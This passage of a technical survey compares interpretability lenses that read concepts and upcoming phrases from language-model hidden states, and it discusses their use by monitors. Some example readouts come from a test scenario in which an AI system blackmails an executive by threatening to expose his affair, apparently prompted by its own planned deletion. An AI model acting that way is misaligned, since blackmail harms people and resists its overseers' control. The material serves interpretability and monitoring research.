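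The decoder can also supply part of the answer. A learned prompt has only 40,960 adjustable numbers per layer, against nearly 17 million in a linear map between states, so it has little room to store phrases, but the frozen model it is used with has plenty. If a state represents only "where Madison Square Garden is", the later layers might still produce "New York City" from stored knowledge. The readout would then show what the model can work out from the state, which may be more than the state contains.

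The appended tokens help as well. In the equations for both transplant methods, the decoder receives the true tokens in between, so it has seen "New York" before it has to produce "City". On names, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead. At four tokens ahead, the decoder already has three correct tokens to go on, so the small decline doesn't by itself show that the hidden state encodes tokens that far ahead. The linear maps get no such help, which makes the comparison between methods less even than it appears in the table. The learned prompt's score for later tokens at layer 28 is one way to measure the help. The transplanted state cannot influence later positions from that layer, so any remaining accuracy must come from the prompt and the appended tokens.

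Finally, a state can contain information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. Given the state at the end of the prompt, a small classifier could often predict which of four animals the model would introduce. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the states at that position, in every layer, with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original.

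### How far ahead the signal reaches

In newer tests on ordinary text, probes could predict tokens only a short distance ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on passages from the Pile to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes were no better than a unigram baseline, which ignores the hidden state and guesses the most frequent tokens. This held at every layer of all three models tested.

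Results are similar for text written during step-by-step reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a small nonlinear adapter to predict up to eight tokens ahead. The true token was among the adapter's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but not for later ones. This result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically on the test tasks, and predictions were less accurate for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The adapter could predict further ahead on tasks whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as counting whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Even there, its accuracy at predicting the answer stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to at least 94%.

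Neither study used a learned prompt, so both may miss information that only the model's own later layers can extract. They do show that little information about tokens more than a few positions ahead is available in a simple form. A more flexible probe does not guarantee a clearer answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave small neural networks the states from all layers and all earlier positions of a 0.3-billion-parameter model, and the results on long-range planning were still inconclusive.

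A state can affect distant text without specifying its words. Elie, in *J-space, open models* (2026), split the Jacobian by distance in six open models to measure how strongly a small change to a state affects later outputs. The effect on the next position was at most a quarter of the immediate effect. In two models re-measured on longer text, the effect kept shrinking with distance, with no clear end point out to about 1,500 tokens. An AI model ran these experiments almost autonomously, and Elie calls the work "vibe coded", so the exact figures need checking. Such a weak influence might carry information about topic or style. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that the line break between two paragraphs already carries information about the topic of the second, which is much less specific than a prediction of the next eight tokens.

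### Multi-token prediction from ordinary models

Engineers want several tokens at once for a different reason: a model that drafts ahead and then checks its draft runs faster. Their results include a baseline that every forecasting lens should face. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, computed the second token's probability by summing over possible first tokens:

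P(second = z) = sum, over first tokens y, of P(y | text) × P(z | text, y)

Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.8 and "Manhattan" 0.2 as the first token. If "York" follows "New" with probability 0.95 and never follows "Manhattan", its probability as the second token is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The method requires no training, but it runs the model again for every plausible first token, and each further position multiplies the number of runs.

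Mehra and colleagues compared this sum with extra output layers, called heads, that they trained to predict the second token directly from the hidden states. On German-to-English translation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the sum had the right token in its top five 77.7% of the time, compared with 60.7% for heads on the frozen model. Training the model together with the heads raised the heads' figure to 66.7% at best. The researchers attribute this to the upper layers specialising in the next token and discarding much of the information about later ones, which fits the middle-layer peak in GPT-J. Giving the heads a weighted mix of all layers slightly improved accuracy in three of the four model sizes.

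Drafting can also work without new heads. Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, appended placeholder tokens to the text, each with the average embedding (input vector) of the prompt, and took the frozen model's outputs at those positions as guesses about later tokens. The model then checked the guesses and kept only exact matches. With Llama 3 models, this gained 7% to 11% more tokens per run than lookahead decoding, which drafts from short token sequences collected during generation. That is a fairly small improvement for a method that uses the whole model to draft. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues, in *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), lightly fine-tuned a model so that it generated code and mathematics nearly five times as fast, and chat almost two and a half times as fast. This difference again suggests that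 how far ahead a model can predict depends on how constrained the text is.

None of this shows that one hidden state contains the later tokens, because the placeholders can attend to the entire prompt, and computing the sum requires processing the text again for every candidate.

### Carrying a rhyme and using it

Planning is a stronger claim than prediction. Hanna and Ameisen require that a representation of the later word cause the model to produce that word, and that it also shape the words in between so that they lead up to it. By this standard, Qwen3-14B plans over a very short distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Features (directions that each stand for one concept) for "accountant" are already active at "is", and suppressing such features makes the correct "an" less likely.

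Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer distance, because the second rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between hidden states from lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Except in the models worst at rhyming, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the models normally rhyme. The words before the rhyme changed too, as when a line from Gemma 2 9B went from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

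But steering at the last word of the first line may only change the model's record of which sound to match, and the model can look that up when it reaches the end of the second line. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it comes after the rhyme word and before any of the second line. Ma and Rui found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each of three families. When they replaced the state there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The replacement had almost no effect in the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, although replacing the state at the rhyme word itself worked well in most of them. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far larger than the uncertainty.

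The evidence is also divided on whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme and found that the resulting line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. In most of the couplets they traced, the model retrieved the rhyme sound only near the end of the line. A rhyme predicted from the hidden state at the line break could therefore be correct in nearly all of these models, even though only one of them uses that information there.

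### When to use a forecast, and what it has to beat

The modest version of the 2023 finding holds, which is that a single hidden state often carries information about the token after next, and sometimes about a few more. The accuracy of nearly 50% does not transfer to arbitrary text, because it was measured at easy test positions and with appended tokens. It also doesn't show whether the model plans ahead.

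Anyone with the model and the text can see what comes next by running the model, several times if the output varies. Predicting upcoming tokens from a hidden state is useful for finding where a phrase such as "Back to the Future" first becomes available, or which word a fragment such as "black" is about to become. Like the tuned lens, these predictions are unsuitable for finding intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, however many tokens they cover.

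The baselines depend on which other explanation the user needs to exclude.

| Baseline | What a tie with it would mean |
|---|---|
| Unigram and n-gram counts | The lens has found common tokens and phrases |
| Copying what followed the same words earlier in the prompt | The text repeats itself |
| The same decoder and appended tokens, with a state from unrelated text | The decoder supplies the answer |
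| The model's own summed forecast from the full text | The lens has lost almost nothing |

A lens has to beat the first three baselines at every reported distance, because a bigram score two tokens ahead doesn't indicate how well chance would do four tokens ahead. The summed forecast is closer to a ceiling because it has access to the whole text. To show that the model is preparing the phrase, the tester also has to replace the hidden state and check whether the later text changes to match.

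## Computing a direction for each phrase on a fixed list

A forecast is little help for a concept that the model uses but never writes, and the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. For longer names, a workaround that takes little compute is to use the J-lens vector of the first token. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) does this for names such as "metric space" and reports their results separately. But names that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", then get the same vector. The alternative is to list the phrases of interest in advance and compute a direction in activation space for each one.

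### How to build a template vector

Gurnee and colleagues started from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they asked Claude to write short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The passages had to vary in topic, framing and register and could not contain the word. They ran the model under study on every passage, took the hidden state at the last token, and averaged these states for each word at each layer. The average for "blackmail" shows what the hidden state tends to look like just before "blackmail", however many tokens the word has.

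Two corrections turn this average, μ_w, into the template vector t_w. The first subtracts μ, the average over the passages for all words. The second multiplies by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable in directions where the states hardly vary.

To see what the second correction does, suppose a hidden state has two unrelated numbers. One tracks how formal the text is and has a variance of 100, and the other tracks threats and has a variance of 1. Before "blackmail", formality is 5 above its mean and threat is 2 above. The raw difference, (5, 2), points mostly towards formality, even though formality is only half a standard deviation above its mean and threat is two. Dividing each number by its variance gives (0.05, 2), which points almost entirely towards threats. Statisticians call this the linear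 discriminant direction and use it to tell contexts that lead up to w from contexts that lead up to other words.

To read an activation, the tester projects it onto every template vector at that layer and ranks the results, with no unembedding step. Steering and swaps work as they do with J-lens vectors.

The list can include phrases as well as words. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes a template lens with 13,174 entries for all 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. A larger version adds 557 phrases. The collection gives "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means" as examples of what such a lens can name.

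### Stein's lemma and where it fails

A J-lens vector comes from gradients. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), it is the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts, so a tiny push along it raises the token's score more, on average, than an equally large push in any other direction. The template procedure only compares averages, but Stein's lemma gives a reason to expect a similar direction.

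Let x be the hidden state and g(x) the probability that w comes next. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is the average gradient, which is roughly what the J-lens computes for a single-token w. The right side contains the average displacement of the states from their mean, with each state weighted by the probability of w given that state. This average equals P(w)(μ_w − μ), where P(w) is the overall probability of w. Apart from λ, the right side is therefore P(w) times the template vector, so the average gradient and the template vector point in the same direction.

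In the simplest case, x is a single number. Suppose it has mean 0 and variance 4, and g(x) = 0.5 + 0.1x, ignoring the extremes where a probability would have to level off. The average of g(x) times x is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and dividing that by the variance gives the slope, 0.1, without changing x.

This works for any distribution when g is a straight line, but the Gaussian assumption matters when g is curved. The probability of a particular word is very curved, because it is close to zero for nearly all hidden states and climbs steeply for a few. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two sides can differ.

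The lemma also requires g to depend only on x, but later layers can use attention to read earlier token positions directly. Passages that lead up to "blackmail" mention secrets and demands at those positions. Unlike a gradient with respect to x, a comparison of averages can't exclude this route, so the template vector includes any features of x that happen to accompany secrets and demands, even if those features don't help produce the word.

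There are smaller mismatches too. The J-lens takes gradients of the final hidden state, not of probabilities. It also counts effects on later positions, whereas every template passage stops just before its word. The passages reflect Claude's judgement about which word comes next, and the model under study may differ.

### Tests by length of the hidden word

On the 126 multi-hop prompts described earlier, only the template lens handled longer names. For example, when the unstated intermediate was "photosynthesis", the template lens ranked the whole word first, while the J-lens found at best the fragment "phot".

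Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with swaps. They used 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones, and counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept. The success rate dropped significantly for longer names with J-lens vectors, but not with template vectors. In one case, they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template vector with the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change.

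For single-token names, the two lenses were about equally good. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swaps in these tests, but the order reversed on the original multi-hop benchmark, which has 50 single-token intermediates. With 50 items, a score of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so small differences mean little. The template lens's performance was steady across lengths, but there were only about 30 prompts per length on average. That is too few to rule out a moderate decline, though enough to show the J-lens's much steeper decline.

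The Tchaikovsky swap has another possible explanation. Passages that lead up to "Tchaikovsky" are often about Russia, so his template vector may also contain some "Russian", and swapping it for Beethoven's could change the answer directly, without going through the composer. Nanda raised the same worry about France and Paris. A comparison with swaps of the answers' own directions resolved this worry for the J-lens in Claude. That comparison matters even more for template vectors, because they come from associations.

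### Faults of the template lens

The template lens's most serious fault is that it sometimes shows the answer in early layers, where it should show the intermediate. The tuned lens does this too, probably because both methods fit a linear predictor of the model's output. If the lemma's assumptions held well enough, template vectors would behave like J-lens vectors and avoid this problem. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding some form of causal measurement to the procedure would help.

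The 67% success rate on next words, reported earlier, comes from the final layer, where naming the next word should be easiest. Normalising the hidden state first helps somewhat. A few words rank near the top of many unrelated readouts. Gurnee and colleagues delete these words from the list, which works but prevents the lens from showing them when they are relevant. Comparing each word's score with its usual score on unrelated transcripts might be better.

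Each word also needs a few hundred forward passes. Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens for five open models, using 200 passages for each of 38,400 entries, or about 7.7 million passages per model.

### Vectors from reading the phrase

Another way to get a vector for a phrase, without collecting passages, is to run the phrase through the model and record a hidden state. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* did this with the names of countries and capitals. It put each name after "She travelled to", ran the text through Llama-2-7b, and kept the hidden state at the name's last token. It then tested whether adding and subtracting these vectors gives the right capital, as in Paris − France + Japan = Tokyo. With the raw hidden states, the answer was right about half the time. After a further transformation, accuracy was comparable to the model's when prompted with the same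 task. Analogies test how the vectors relate to each other, but not whether a vector can be used to detect its concept in an activation recorded while the model is doing something else.

Gong and colleagues designed their method, Concept Lens, for that harder job, and it builds its vectors only when someone wants a readout. To find candidate phrases, it takes opening tokens from the top 100 of a J-lens or R-lens ranking and places each one after the original prompt and a line about the concept that the model will think of. The model then completes the phrase. In the riddle about an object whose gravity traps light, the opening "black" leads to "black hole". The search allows up to four tokens per phrase and keeps at most 25 phrases per layer.

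Next, each candidate C needs a vector that owes nothing to the riddle. The method gives the model a fixed text that asks it to remember C and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." This relies on the effect in the "crookedly" example, where a concept stayed readable while the model processed unrelated words. Concept Lens takes the hidden states at the tokens of the unrelated sentence, subtracts the usual state at each token, and forms a weighted average:

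v_C = α₁(h₁(C) − μ₁) + α₂(h₂(C) − μ₂) + …

Here h₁(C) is the state at the first of these tokens when the text contains an instruction to remember C, and μ₁ is the average state at that token over 300 single-token words. The weights α are also computed from those words, and a position gets a larger weight if the differences found there agree better with the words' J-lens vectors.

The vector is specific to the layer where the method recorded it. To read out at another layer, the method solves for the vector that would have the same effect on the final hidden state, according to that layer's J. The score is the cosine similarity (how closely two directions agree, with a maximum of 1) between the normalised J v_C and the normalised J h. The method scores single tokens the same way, so it ranks "black hole" against the whole vocabulary.

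On the 500 split words from the earlier averaging test, these vectors identified the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 67% for the averages. The vectors still differ from the originals. In a related check using the R-lens, the median cosine similarity between a derived direction and the true one was only 0.34 to 0.45.

### Concept Lens and the template lens on 2,400 riddles

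For the main test, Gong and colleagues chose pairs of concepts with names of two to four tokens and had GPT-5.5 write a riddle for each concept. Both riddles in a pair ask for the same kind of fact, and neither contains its concept or its answer. The riddle for "black hole", for example, asks for the boundary around the object, which is the event horizon. After filtering, 1,200 pairs remained. About 37% of the concepts are single words, such as "blackmail", and the rest have two to four words.

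The table shows how often the right concept reached the top ten at any of the model's middle layers. The last column gives results for an ablation in which the R-lens still scores the candidates, but the model proposes them from the riddle alone, without an opening token from a lens.

| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | R-lens scoring, no lens clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
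| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 41.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 37.4% | 52.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9% | 23.1% | 40.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 46.5% | 61.8% | 55.3% |

The template lens does poorly here mainly because its list contained only 25.7% of the concepts. When the concept was on the list, the lens found it 77% to 91% of the time. A list of 12,800 entries, about the original size, would have covered 10.8%. The entries came from WordNet, a dictionary database, but more than a quarter of the riddles are about people, characters, organisations or institutions, few of which appear in a dictionary. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to every method's candidates, the template lens reached 67.5% to 80.8%, compared with 80.2% to 98.8% for Concept Lens with the J-lens. On the 70-billion-parameter model,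 the difference was only 2.5 points. So template vectors may be nearly as good as Concept Lens in large models when the concept is on the list.

The last column, however, shows that much of Concept Lens's success comes from the riddle's text, not from the lens's clue. On Qwen3.6-27B, the clue made the results worse. A reader who sees "black hole" in the output therefore can't tell from these scores how much of it came from the activation.

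The scores also depend heavily on the layer and the wording. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the top ten phrases included the right concept for only 1.1% of riddles with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. Gong and colleagues explain that first tokens become readable mostly around layers 50 to 60 in this model. They also reworded 1,518 of the riddles as questions or instructions. With the J-lens, Gemma-3-12B did at least as well as before, with the right concept in the top ten for 43% to 56% of riddles, but Qwen3-14B dropped to between 0.3% and 4.2%. Qwen3-14B may not form the intermediate concept in response to such prompts, or the lens may fail to find it, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

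### Does the ranking follow the activation?

Gong and colleagues tested more directly whether the activation matters. They pooled the candidates for both riddles in a pair, kept the vectors fixed, and scored the candidates against the activation from each riddle in turn. The right concept was in the top ten of the pool for 61% to 88% of riddles with the matching activation, but for only 1% to 11% with the partner's activation.

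The ranking clearly follows the activation, but this doesn't show how precisely. The two riddles usually concern different subjects, so a score that reflected only the subject would still do well on much of this test. If each riddle contributed a full 25 candidates, such a score would put the right concept in the top ten 40% of the time and first 4% of the time. The right concept actually came first 5% to 13% of the time. At a single layer, Concept Lens narrows the options well but seldom ranks the exact phrase first.

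Pairs of concepts that share a first token are a stricter test, because that token can't distinguish them. Concept Lens preferred the right concept for both riddles in 19 to 26 of the 37 such pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would be right for both in about nine pairs.

The scoring stage also has to outperform a method that needs no lens, which is to rank the candidate answers to the riddle by their probability as continuations of the text. Gong and colleagues compared the two methods on the same candidates. Concept Lens put the right concept in the top ten more often on all five models, by 28 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 14 on Gemma-3-12B. On the other three, the lead was only two to four points, and Concept Lens was scored on its best result across 32 to 52 layers, while the probability ranking produced a single result. On Qwen3-14B, the probability ranking put the right concept first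 more often, 33% of the time against 20%. For these three models, the activation probably adds little to what a reader could work out from the prompt.

### Swaps with phrase vectors

The swap results favour Concept Lens more clearly. Gong and colleagues removed the original concept's direction from the last 12 positions of the riddle and added the partner's direction at the last few. They set the strength of the added direction from the partner riddle's activation, so they could not tune it to improve the result. A trial counted as a success if the partner's answer entered the model's top ten, and as a clean swap if the original answer also dropped out.

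| Vectors used | Partner's answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 28% to 61% | 16% to 59% |
| Template lens | 7% to 28% | 1% to 10% |
| Random directions | 2% to 5% | 1% to 2% |

Removing the original concept without adding the new one brought the partner's answer into the top ten only 4% to 5% of the time, so damage alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, getting an answer into the top ten is easier than changing the model's answer. The vector for "black hole" may also contain some of "event horizon", just as the vector for "Tchaikovsky" may contain some of "Russian".

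Template vectors may have worked well for swaps in Claude and so badly here because the models, passages and editing rules all differ, and because Gong and colleagues built this version of the template lens as a baseline for their own method. A deeper reason may be that errors in a vector do more harm in interventions than in readouts. Nanda expects this of J-lens vectors in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, because an intervention writes the error into the model along with the concept, and the same should hold for template vectors. A direction that separates contexts well can still be a poor one to add. In the example with formality and threats, states before "blackmail" differ from the average by (5, 2), but the template vector is (0.05, 2), so adding it produces a state unlike the ones that normally precede the word. The template vector would be the most effective direction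 to push only if Stein's lemma held.

### When a fixed list is enough

The two methods spend their computing time at different stages. These are Gong and colleagues' measurements for Qwen3.6-27B, with readouts at 52 layers.

| | Template lens | Concept Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 38,400 fixed entries | Up to 25 new phrases per layer |
| What the readout needs | The activation | The activation and the prompt |
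| Storage | 43 GiB | 5 GiB |
| Typical time per prompt | 0.56 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

Preparing the template lens for a short list takes little money or time, although the totals given earlier looked high. Averaged over 38,400 entries, preparation costs four or five cents and takes two or three seconds on an A100 per entry. At that rate, 500 phrases would cost about $25 and take less than half an hour. The mean and covariance should still come from passages on a wide range of subjects, since otherwise the vectors will only distinguish the 500 phrases from one another.

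A fixed list is therefore enough for someone who knows what to look for and wants to check many transcripts for it, such as a monitor looking for "blackmail" or "prompt injection". The readout also doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't generate a phrase to fit it. The list should include close alternatives, since "blackmail" may rank first only because "bribery" and "negotiation" are missing. The lens can also show the answer early, which makes it a poor guide to the order in which concepts arise.

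Concept Lens is the better choice when there are too many possible concepts to list, as with people and organisations, provided that the tester also runs it on mismatched activations and compares its results with the model's own guesses from the text. With either method, a high rank shows at most that the activation resembles the phrase's vector. To show that the model uses the concept, the tester still needs to do a swap, and Concept Lens currently has the better vectors for swaps in open models.

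## Generating short phrases without a fixed list

The oracle lens, described in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, generates phrases from the activation alone, whereas Concept Lens uses the prompt to find its candidates. In the main setting, for Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens returns ten four-token phrases whose vectors should approximately add up to the activation.

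### From template vectors to generated phrases

The method starts from template vectors, which are averages of the hidden states just before a phrase, corrected as described earlier. Nobody can build one for every four-token phrase, so Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model, the reconstructor, to take in a phrase and estimate its template vector. The training examples were template vectors for phrases from the assistant's replies. The reconstructor can then estimate a vector for a phrase that has no template, such as "delete keys while iterating". The researchers froze it after training so that later training could not change it.

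Next they trained a phrase generator, the oracle, which receives an activation and writes phrases. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was how well the phrases' vectors rebuilt the activation, so nobody had to label phrases as right or wrong. *Oracle Lens (AO)*, a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, describes one such run: 600 steps, 64 attempts in each group, and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gong and colleagues explain that the pipeline first builds a dictionary of phrase vectors, breaks activations down into entries from it, and gives the generator the results as worked examples to start from.

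To read a new activation x, the lens samples K phrases, has the reconstructor turn each phrase p into a vector r(p), and looks for the weights that give the closest fit:

x ≈ c₁ r(p₁) + c₂ r(p₂) + … + c_K r(p_K), with every c ≥ 0

Suppose x = (2, 1, 3), and the generator produces "threaten him quietly", with vector (1, 0, 0), and "his private life", with vector (0, 1, 0). The best weights are 2 and 1, which leave (0, 0, 3) unexplained. The phrases therefore account for (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 9), or about 36%, of the squared length of x.

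Banning negative weights keeps the list readable. Without the ban, if "praise him openly" had the vector (−1, 0, 0), it could get a weight of −2 and fit the activation as well as "threaten him quietly" does. The reader would then see a phrase that means the opposite of what the activation represents.

### What 31% of whitened variance means

On transcripts kept out of training, the Haiku 4.5 lens explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's turns. Whitening rescales activations so that they have the same variance in every direction.

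Whitening changes the score a lot. In the earlier example, formality had a variance of 100 and threats a variance of 1. A description that captured formality perfectly and ignored threats would explain 99% of the raw variance but only 50% of the whitened variance. Whitening prevents a lens from scoring well by describing only the directions that vary most. It also enlarges directions that hardly vary and may contain only noise, so even a very good set of phrases would fall well short of 100%.

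Ten random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would explain at most about 0.2% of the whitened variance, so chance alone would not produce 31%. A harder baseline is ten phrases that the generator wrote for a different activation, because phrases that suit almost any assistant reply would also explain some of the variance.

### What a phrase adds to a fragment

These phrases come from three of the nine prompts that Gurnee and colleagues present.

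| Prompt | Token | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system could blackmail an executive | "as", in an email's sign-off | "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and", "personal leverage over him" |
| A user mentions a dose of acetaminophen | "Can", at the start of the user's next message | "this dosage be toxic", "that's dangerous!" |
| A Python function contains a bug | The indentation before "return" | "delete keys while iterating", "TypeError: dictionary changed" |

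A reader might guess from the J-lens fragments "black" and "ext" that the blackmail transcript involves blackmail or extortion. The generated phrases add the target and the method, which is to reveal his affair. In the overdose case, the phrases connect the danger to the dose before the assistant replies. When the researchers allowed 16 tokens per phrase, the blackmail readout included "The blackmail attempt focuses on the executive's personal life".

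In the code example, the generated phrase names a TypeError, but Python raises a RuntimeError when a program deletes dictionary keys while looping over them. Haiku 4.5 may have predicted the wrong error, or its activation may have represented only "an error about a changed dictionary" and the generator added a familiar name. Someone debugging the model would want to know which happened, but couldn't tell from the phrase alone.

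All three readouts came from a single run without random sampling, so the researchers did not pick them from several attempts at the same activation, though they did choose the prompts and positions. For two of the other six prompts, they ran the generator five times and showed the set that explained the most variance.

### Upcoming text at most tokens, commentary at delimiters

At most positions, the phrases look like text that could come next. At full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they often comment on the situation instead, sometimes in the first person. One example is the remark about "my own deletion" at an email's timestamp, mentioned earlier. The buggy function is another, since the model wrote only "return d" when Gurnee and colleagues sampled continuations at the indentation.

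They argue that the difference lies in the activations, because the reward depends only on reconstruction and the training doesn't treat delimiters differently from other tokens. If so, directions for upcoming text would best explain the activation at most tokens, while directions for text about the situation would best explain it at delimiters.

The researchers noticed this tendency but report no count of how often it holds, and their own examples include exceptions. For example, "As" is an ordinary word, yet the phrases at that word describe a blackmail plan that the email's next words would be unlikely to contain.

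The position of the commentary may instead be an artifact of the training text. Remarks such as "This would be equivalent to…" usually open a sentence, so the template passages before them tend to end in a full stop or a line break. The resulting vectors may therefore include a component for "a sentence has just ended", which would match the state at any full stop, however the model had interpreted the situation. Taking the phrases from an assistant's replies could strengthen the effect, because assistants comment often. This would explain why commentary appears at delimiters, but not why the comment at that timestamp was about deletion. Some of the content must still come from the activation or from the generator's guess about it.

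Training two lenses on different text would help separate the explanations. The data may already exist, since *local-workspace* (2026), a public archive of oracle-lens material, has sets labelled "pt" (presumably pretraining text) and "chat", each with its own whitening statistics. A tester could train one lens on each set and apply both to the same delimiters. If only the chat lens produced commentary, the training text would be the cause. If both did, the sentence-opening problem would remain, because ordinary prose also puts remarks after full stops.

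A second experiment could remove that problem by using vectors made differently. The phrase vectors in the *thinkies v3* collection come from a model instructed to focus on a phrase while writing a fixed neutral text. Each vector is the model's average state over that text, across 16 wordings of the instruction, minus a general average. The neutral text is the same for every phrase, so the subtraction should remove anything that marks a sentence boundary. The tester would fit delimiter activations with these vectors, including vectors for both commentary phrases and likely continuations. If commentary still received most of the weight, Gurnee and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

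The J-lens already gives commentary phrases some support. Its readouts include the "what does it mean" tokens mentioned earlier, which are closer to commentary than to a forecast, even though it uses no phrase collection or generator. *towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* describes a way to test whether a model uses such tokens. The test subtracts their directions at punctuation and the chat-template tokens that follow, then checks whether the model still understands puns, rhymes and implied wordplay, with random directions as a control. The same procedure would work for commentary phrases.

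The commentary may also be a forecast of text much further ahead. An assistant that reads about its own deletion may well mention it in its reply, which comes long after the email's timestamp in the text. To check this, the tester would let the sampled continuations run to the end of the reply and search them for the comment.

### Does a frozen reconstructor prevent confabulation?

A natural language autoencoder also turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation, but its two parts are trained together. They can therefore learn to use words in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. For example, the first part could write "Tuesday" whenever an activation contains some feature unrelated to days, and the second could learn to turn "Tuesday" back into that feature. This would improve reconstruction even though the description would be false.

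In the oracle lens, the reconstructor was trained on fixed targets, and its training ended before the generator's reinforcement learning began. It therefore still maps "Tuesday" to the vector for contexts that lead up to "Tuesday", so writing that word helps the generator only if the activation resembles those contexts. The final fit can only add such vectors together. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues "suspect" that the oracle lens confabulates less, but they did not measure how often either method confabulates.

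The argument holds for private codes, but false statements can get through in other ways. A wrong word may go uncorrected if it barely affects the vector. If the reconstructor gives "TypeError: dictionary changed" and "RuntimeError: dictionary changed" nearly the same vector, both earn nearly the same reward, and the generator will write whichever its language training favours. The reward may also fail to correct errors about who does what to whom. Dawlah and colleagues found almost no information about this in the part of an activation that the J-lens can read. If template vectors have the same weakness, "personal leverage over him" and "his leverage over me" would score about equally well, though they are very different findings for a monitor.

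Freezing the reconstructor also preserves its errors. Reinforcement learning is good at finding inputs that a fixed scorer overrates, and a frozen reconstructor is never trained to correct those scores. The odd grammar of "this dosage be toxic" may be a sign that training favored phrases that work for the reconstructor over phrases that are clear to a human reader, although the four-token limit could also explain it.

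A user can check individual details without retraining by changing one word in a phrase, computing the new vector and repeating the fit. If "RuntimeError" fits as well as "TypeError", the readout gives no evidence for either. Testing the argument itself would require training two generators from the same starting point, one against a frozen reconstructor and the other against one that keeps learning, and then counting each generator's false statements about texts whose facts are known.

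The frozen design also reconstructs much less. For Qwen3.6-27B, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that reinforcement learning raised variance explained from 53% to about 78%. Public oracle lenses for the same model reach 17% to 19%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the methods read different layers and the oracle-lens figures are for whitened activations. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their lens picks out only what the model could readily put into words, while an autoencoder tries to rebuild everything. A low score could also mean that the lens misses a lot.

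### Results from public versions

The 17% to 19% range comes from *Oracle Lens*, which tested versions trained with different recipes. Raising the number of labels from 30,000 to 100,000 improved one recipe only slightly, from 17.2% to 18.8%. A single lens that reads eleven layers, every fourth one from 20 to 60, averaged 17.8%. The earlier cost estimate is for one layer, but this result suggests that the total need not grow in proportion to the number of layers.

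*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tests whether the phrases are informative. The researchers showed Qwen3.6-27B a file of buggy code without a question, and the lens produced ten readouts of the activation at the end-of-file token in layer 60. A judge model scored the readouts, and the researchers checked its evidence by hand. They also ran the lens on 24 matching files without the bug and subtracted those files' scores.

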